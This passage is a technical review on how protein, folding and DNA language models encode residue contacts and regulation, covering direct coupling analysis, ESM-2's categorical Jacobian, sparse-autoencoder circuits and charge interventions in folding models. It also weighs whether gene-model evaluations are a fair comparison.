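$$-\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8 & 0.64\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0.64 & 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-2.78 & 2.22 & 0\\ 2.22 & -4.56 & 2.22\\ 0 & 2.22 & -2.78\end{pmatrix},$$

where the two real contacts have a coupling of 2.22 and the false one has 0.

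*Direct coupling analysis* applies this idea to whole alignments. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, use a version that codes each position as 20 columns of zeros and ones, one per amino acid, and computes

$$W = -(\mathrm{Cov} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The term $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable when sequences are scarce, but it leaves some indirect correlation in the result. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the couplings are 1.26 for the chain's real contacts and 0.22 for the false one. Each pair of positions has 400 couplings in $W$, and the pair's score, $c_{ij}$, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

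A last step, the *average product correction*, subtracts what the two residues' overall totals would predict:

$$c'_{ij} = c_{ij} - \frac{\left(\sum_k c_{kj}\right)\left(\sum_k c_{ik}\right)}{\sum_{k,l} c_{kl}}.$$

The correction removes the advantage of any residue that scores highly with every other residue. According to Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, this background would otherwise obscure the contacts. The correction is routine in protein work and resembles the controls for single-gene properties that removed most of the agreement between Geneformer's attention and TRRUST.

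### Contacts from a protein language model

Meta trained ESM-2, a protein language model, to fill in hidden amino acids in tens of millions of sequences, without using structures or alignments. This task can still separate direct from indirect correlation. In the chain, the best prediction of A from B and C gives B a weight of 0.8 and C a weight of zero.

To read out such weights, Zhang and colleagues changed the input. They replaced residue $i$ with each amino acid $a$ in turn and recorded the change in the model's score for every amino acid $b$ at every other position $j$:

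$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f(x \text{ with } x_i = a)_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}.$$

They call this array the *categorical Jacobian* and convert it to contact scores in the same way as $W$. If $f$ is a linear coupling model, the procedure returns $W$ exactly, so the two methods are comparable. With ESM-2, very small changes to the numerical input had too little effect, and swapping whole amino acids worked best.

The test of the 3-billion-parameter model used 1,431 proteins with known structures. The result for each protein was the number of real contacts among the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart, where $L$ is the protein's length.

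| Method | Trained on known contacts? | Share of top pairs that are contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse covariance of an alignment | no | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | no | 0.80 |
| Contact predictor added to ESM-2 | yes | 0.87 |

A protein of 300 residues has about 38,000 such pairs, and a precision of 0.80 means that about 120 of the top 150 are right. By contrast, none of the 1,000 top-scoring gene pairs in Geneformer's attention was in TRRUST. The protein benchmark favours coevolution, however, because it includes only proteins with more than 1,000 sequences in their alignments.

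Attention works much better here too. Thorstenson ranked ESM-2's attention heads on 10 proteins with known structures, averaged the best few, and tested the average on other proteins. This average matched or beat the categorical Jacobian in every model that both methods could use, except the smallest. It also needs only one run of the model, while the Jacobian needs about 5,700 for a protein of 300 residues. Both methods lost the signal in two models that read sequences in only one direction.

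Zhang and colleagues found that ESM-2's couplings agreed better with those from alignments as the model grew, though agreement levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. Arcadia Science's *Paired residue prediction dependencies in ESM2* (2025) reports that the pattern of dependencies between residues resembles the contact map less in larger models. Both findings may be right, since they compare ESM-2 with different references, but a model that predicts better evidently does not always have a simpler internal graph.

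### Folding physics or stored motifs

ESM-2 might find contacts because it learned how proteins fold, or because it stored which sequence patterns go together. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 18 *isoforms* (different versions of a protein made from one gene) that lack part of a folded region. For example, one version of myoglobin is missing two helices that normally cover a patch of water-avoiding residues, so it probably can't keep its shape.

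Three structure predictors nevertheless predicted almost exactly the usual shape for the remaining part. Their average deviations from normal myoglobin were 0.49 ångströms for AlphaFold2, 1.01 for OmegaFold and 0.81 for ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2. All three left the patch exposed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured the structures of these isoforms, so the errors are probable but unproven.

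Removing two helices is an intervention on the protein, but the predictors produced structures as if the helices were still there. AlphaFold2 made this error even though it was trained on known structures, so training on sequences alone can't be the cause. A model makes the same kind of error when it has only seen the expression of gene X fall naturally and has to predict what happens when a guide RNA forces it down.

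In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two touching segments of 11 residues, then revealed more of the sequence. For segments close together in the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts when about 16 residues were visible on each side. Revealing neighbouring residues was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. Contacts often reappeared suddenly. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the model recovered a contact between two helices only when the number of extra residues on each side rose from 13 to 14.

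They conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of motifs, short sequence patterns that tend to occur together, and retrieves them when it detects both motifs. A rough parameter count makes this plausible. Storing couplings between all positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters, but storing only those for likely contacts would take about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model also detects whole folds, since a long visible stretch of sequence could help with that too.

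Thorstenson's results on less familiar proteins also suggest that ESM-2 relies on stored information. For 29 proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data, and which had no close match in a large sequence database, contact-prediction precision was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on the earlier benchmark. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper bound on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the new proteins may be harder. The definition of a contact also changed between the two benchmarks, from distances between β-carbons to distances between α-carbons. A model that had learned the statistics of protein families without memorising any individual protein would also do worse on the new proteins.

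Extracting coevolution from RNA models is harder. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* finds that the categorical Jacobian is noisy in these models and reports memorisation in common tests of structure prediction. Training on sequences therefore doesn't guarantee a clear contact map.

### Circuits for contact prediction

Because contacts appear suddenly as residues are revealed, researchers can compare two almost identical inputs with very different outputs, which is ideal for tracing a computation. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues studied two such cases in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025). They measured *recovery*, which is 1 if the model predicts the same contacts from the partly hidden sequence as from the full one. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing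 two more residues raised recovery from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

They used sparse autoencoders at eight layers, with 4,096 features each. While running the model on the longer input, they replaced a feature's activity at one position with its value from the shorter input and measured how far recovery fell. They looked for the smallest set of feature–position pairs that had to keep their longer-input values for recovery to stay above 70 per cent of its original level. The set they found contained 2,401 pairs for MetXA, or 0.022 per cent of the total, and 1,801 for TOP2.

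These circuits are small partly because of the experimental design. All the pairs outside a circuit took their values from an input that differed by only two or four residues, so most of those values probably barely changed. The circuit therefore contains what makes the contact appear rather than everything ESM-2 needs to predict it.

Inside the circuits, features in layer 4 respond to short motifs. One is active two positions before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it switched on at position 131 when the researchers revealed the isoleucine at 133. Later features respond to whole *domains*, parts of proteins that fold as units and recur across families. To test a link from a motif feature to a domain feature, Nainani and colleagues proceeded in two steps:

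1. Give the motif feature its shorter-input value and record the activity of the domain feature.
2. In a fresh run on the longer input, set only the domain feature to that recorded value and measure the change in recovery.

This is stricter than Kendiukhov's tracing, because a link counts only as much as it changes the model's prediction. Nearly all the later domain features had at least one strong link from a motif feature.

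The labels are less certain than the links. Across a large sample of proteins, 17 of 23 domain labels had an AUROC above 0.95 by the text's counts, though the abstract gives 18. But in layer 8 of MetXA, switching off four pairs labelled with other domains lowered recovery by 0.060, or 0.015 per pair, and switching off the one pair labelled with MetXA's own domain also lowered it by 0.015. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds, but the labels may instead describe the features too narrowly. The autoencoder also misses much of the activity in that layer. With every feature set to its shorter-input value, the part of the activity that it can't reconstruct still gave a recovery of 0.255, against the 0.40 required.

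Recovery uses ESM-2's own prediction as the reference, not a crystal structure, so these circuits explain how the model reaches a prediction, whether or not it is correct. Nainani and colleagues stress that the links are dependencies inside the model and that their work doesn't address biochemical causes.

ESM Cambrian (ESMC), a much larger model that Candido and colleagues presented in 2026, adds more evidence about structure than about circuits. The contact test in Yoo's seminar slides on the work, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, is a probe, although *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* cites the work as an intervention-based analysis that reveals contacts. A simple classifier learned from 20 proteins to read contacts from ESMC's attention, then predicted them for 20,775 others. Its precision rose with the model's size and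 training compute. This shows that contacts are easy to read from ESMC, but showing which parts of the model produce them would take an intervention.

### Charge and distance in folding models

The clearest interventions on something physical come from models that predict structures. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Each model keeps one set of vectors for residues and another for pairs of residues, and refines both over 48 blocks.

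Lu and colleagues took the model's activity on a protein with a hairpin, a strand that folds back alongside itself, and copied it into the model's run on a protein with two helices at the same place. They also tried the reverse swap. Across roughly 10,000 attempts in total, copying both the residue vectors and the pair vectors throughout the 48 blocks produced the donor protein's shape about 40 per cent of the time. Among those successes, copying only the residue vectors worked best in the first few blocks, and copying only the pair vectors worked best after about block 25.

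They next looked for the property that the early blocks pass on. They found a direction for charge by subtracting the average vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. Pushing one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative turned some of the helices into hairpins in all three models. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart. In later blocks, a linear probe could predict the distance between residues from the pair vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and pushing the vectors towards shorter distances also produced hairpins.

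These models therefore behave as if opposite charges attract and like charges repel, as they do in a real protein. This is stronger evidence than a feature label because the researchers predicted the direction of the change before intervening. But it doesn't show that the models calculate electrostatic forces. Lysine often faces glutamate across the strands of natural hairpins, so a model that had learned only this association from known structures would respond in much the same way.

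*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) describes a similar split between representations in ESMFold, based on an analysis with sparse autoencoders. It classes 91 per cent of the pair representation as geometric, while the residue representation preserves information from the language model. These results should not be credited to training on sequences alone, because developers trained all three folding models on measured structures.

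### Whether the comparison with genes is fair

Contact between two residues is symmetric, so Zhang and colleagues make the categorical Jacobian symmetric before they score it. But gene regulation has a direction, and a model that reverses a regulatory relation is wrong. In the earlier example with genes X and Y, masked training produced the same weight in both directions in all three systems. If that weight were scored as an undirected link, it would be right in two of the systems and wrong only where a hidden gene causes both X and Y. Protein contact tests therefore don't check for much of what gene models get wrong.

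The data are also kinder to proteins. Removing indirect correlation works only if researchers measure the intermediate well. Take the chain again, but add noise of variance 1 to the measurement of B. Its correlation with A and with C falls to 0.57, and the partial correlation between A and C rises from 0 to

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.32}{1 - 0.32} \approx 0.47.$$

A false direct link has appeared. Protein sequences include every residue and identify the amino acids with few errors. RNA counts miss many copies, and the intermediate between two genes is often protein activity, which the counts don't record.

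Evolution may also help. Mutations change individual positions and selection then acts on the results, so an alignment resembles a record of many small experiments. In an atlas, by contrast, the expression levels of genes mostly rise and fall together in large programmes. The comparison to experiments is imperfect because related proteins also share changes by inheritance. Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicate sequences from their alignments to limit this redundancy.

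A crystal structure provides a nearly complete reference list of the contacts in a protein, while reference lists of gene regulation, such as TRRUST, are far from complete.

Finally, Posner and colleagues use different evidence for the two fields. For protein models they cite features that match known biology, and for cell models they cite attention and the prediction of knockdown effects. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found up to 2,548 features per layer of ESM-2 that correlate with known concepts such as binding sites. Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer has about 2,400 annotated features per layer. The criteria for labeling features differ, and a label is weak evidence of mechanism in either case, but the two kinds of model look alike on this evidence.

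A fairer comparison would give gene models and protein models the same task. Gene models could be scored on undirected links after indirect correlations are removed, or protein models could predict how a mutation changes a protein's shape, with the predictions checked in the laboratory. The isoforms come closest to the second test, and the protein models seem to fail on them in a familiar way.

### DNA models and experiments on regulation

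A gene's activity depends partly on *motifs*, here short DNA patterns that transcription factors bind, and on *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from far away. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that sparse-autoencoder features in Evo 2, a DNA language model, correlate with transcription-factor motifs and with exons and introns, which are parts of genes. This is evidence that the features match known annotations of DNA. It doesn't show that they track what controls a gene's activity, because a sequence can match a motif without affecting any gene.

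*Attribution-based diagnostics* also cites work that found the evolutionary tree of species in the embeddings of a DNA model. Learning the tree is an achievement, but shared ancestry makes sequences resemble each other for reasons unrelated to regulation.

Sequence-to-expression models learn to predict measured gene activity from DNA. The direction of causation is clear, because a change in expression doesn't normally change the cell's DNA sequence. But the training data may not show which part of the sequence matters. Suppose motifs M and N always occur together in the training data, and only M raises expression, by 1 unit. A model could give M and N weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1, and its predictions on that data would be equally accurate. Attribution would recover the model's weights correctly in each case, but only the first pair matches the motifs' effects in the cell.

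Three kinds of experiment can check such an attribution, and they test different things.

| Experiment | What differs | What a match would support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter assay | a DNA fragment placed beside a test gene | the motif affects expression | the fragment is outside its normal surroundings |
| Enhancer knockdown | activity of an enhancer in its normal place | the enhancer affects a particular gene | many motifs are silenced at once |
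| Comparison between people | inherited DNA variants | the variant changes expression | people inherit neighbouring variants together |

Deleting N alone in a reporter assay could distinguish the models in the example. If expression stays the same, only the model with weights of 1 and 0 fits the result. The assay couldn't show which gene the fragment controls in a real chromosome; finding that out requires the knockdown.

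High overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Suppose that average expression varies between genes with a standard deviation of 2, while the expression of any one gene varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that predicts each gene's average for everybody would have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{4.04} \approx 0.995$ with the measurements across all genes and people, but it would contain no information about how differences between people's DNA change expression.
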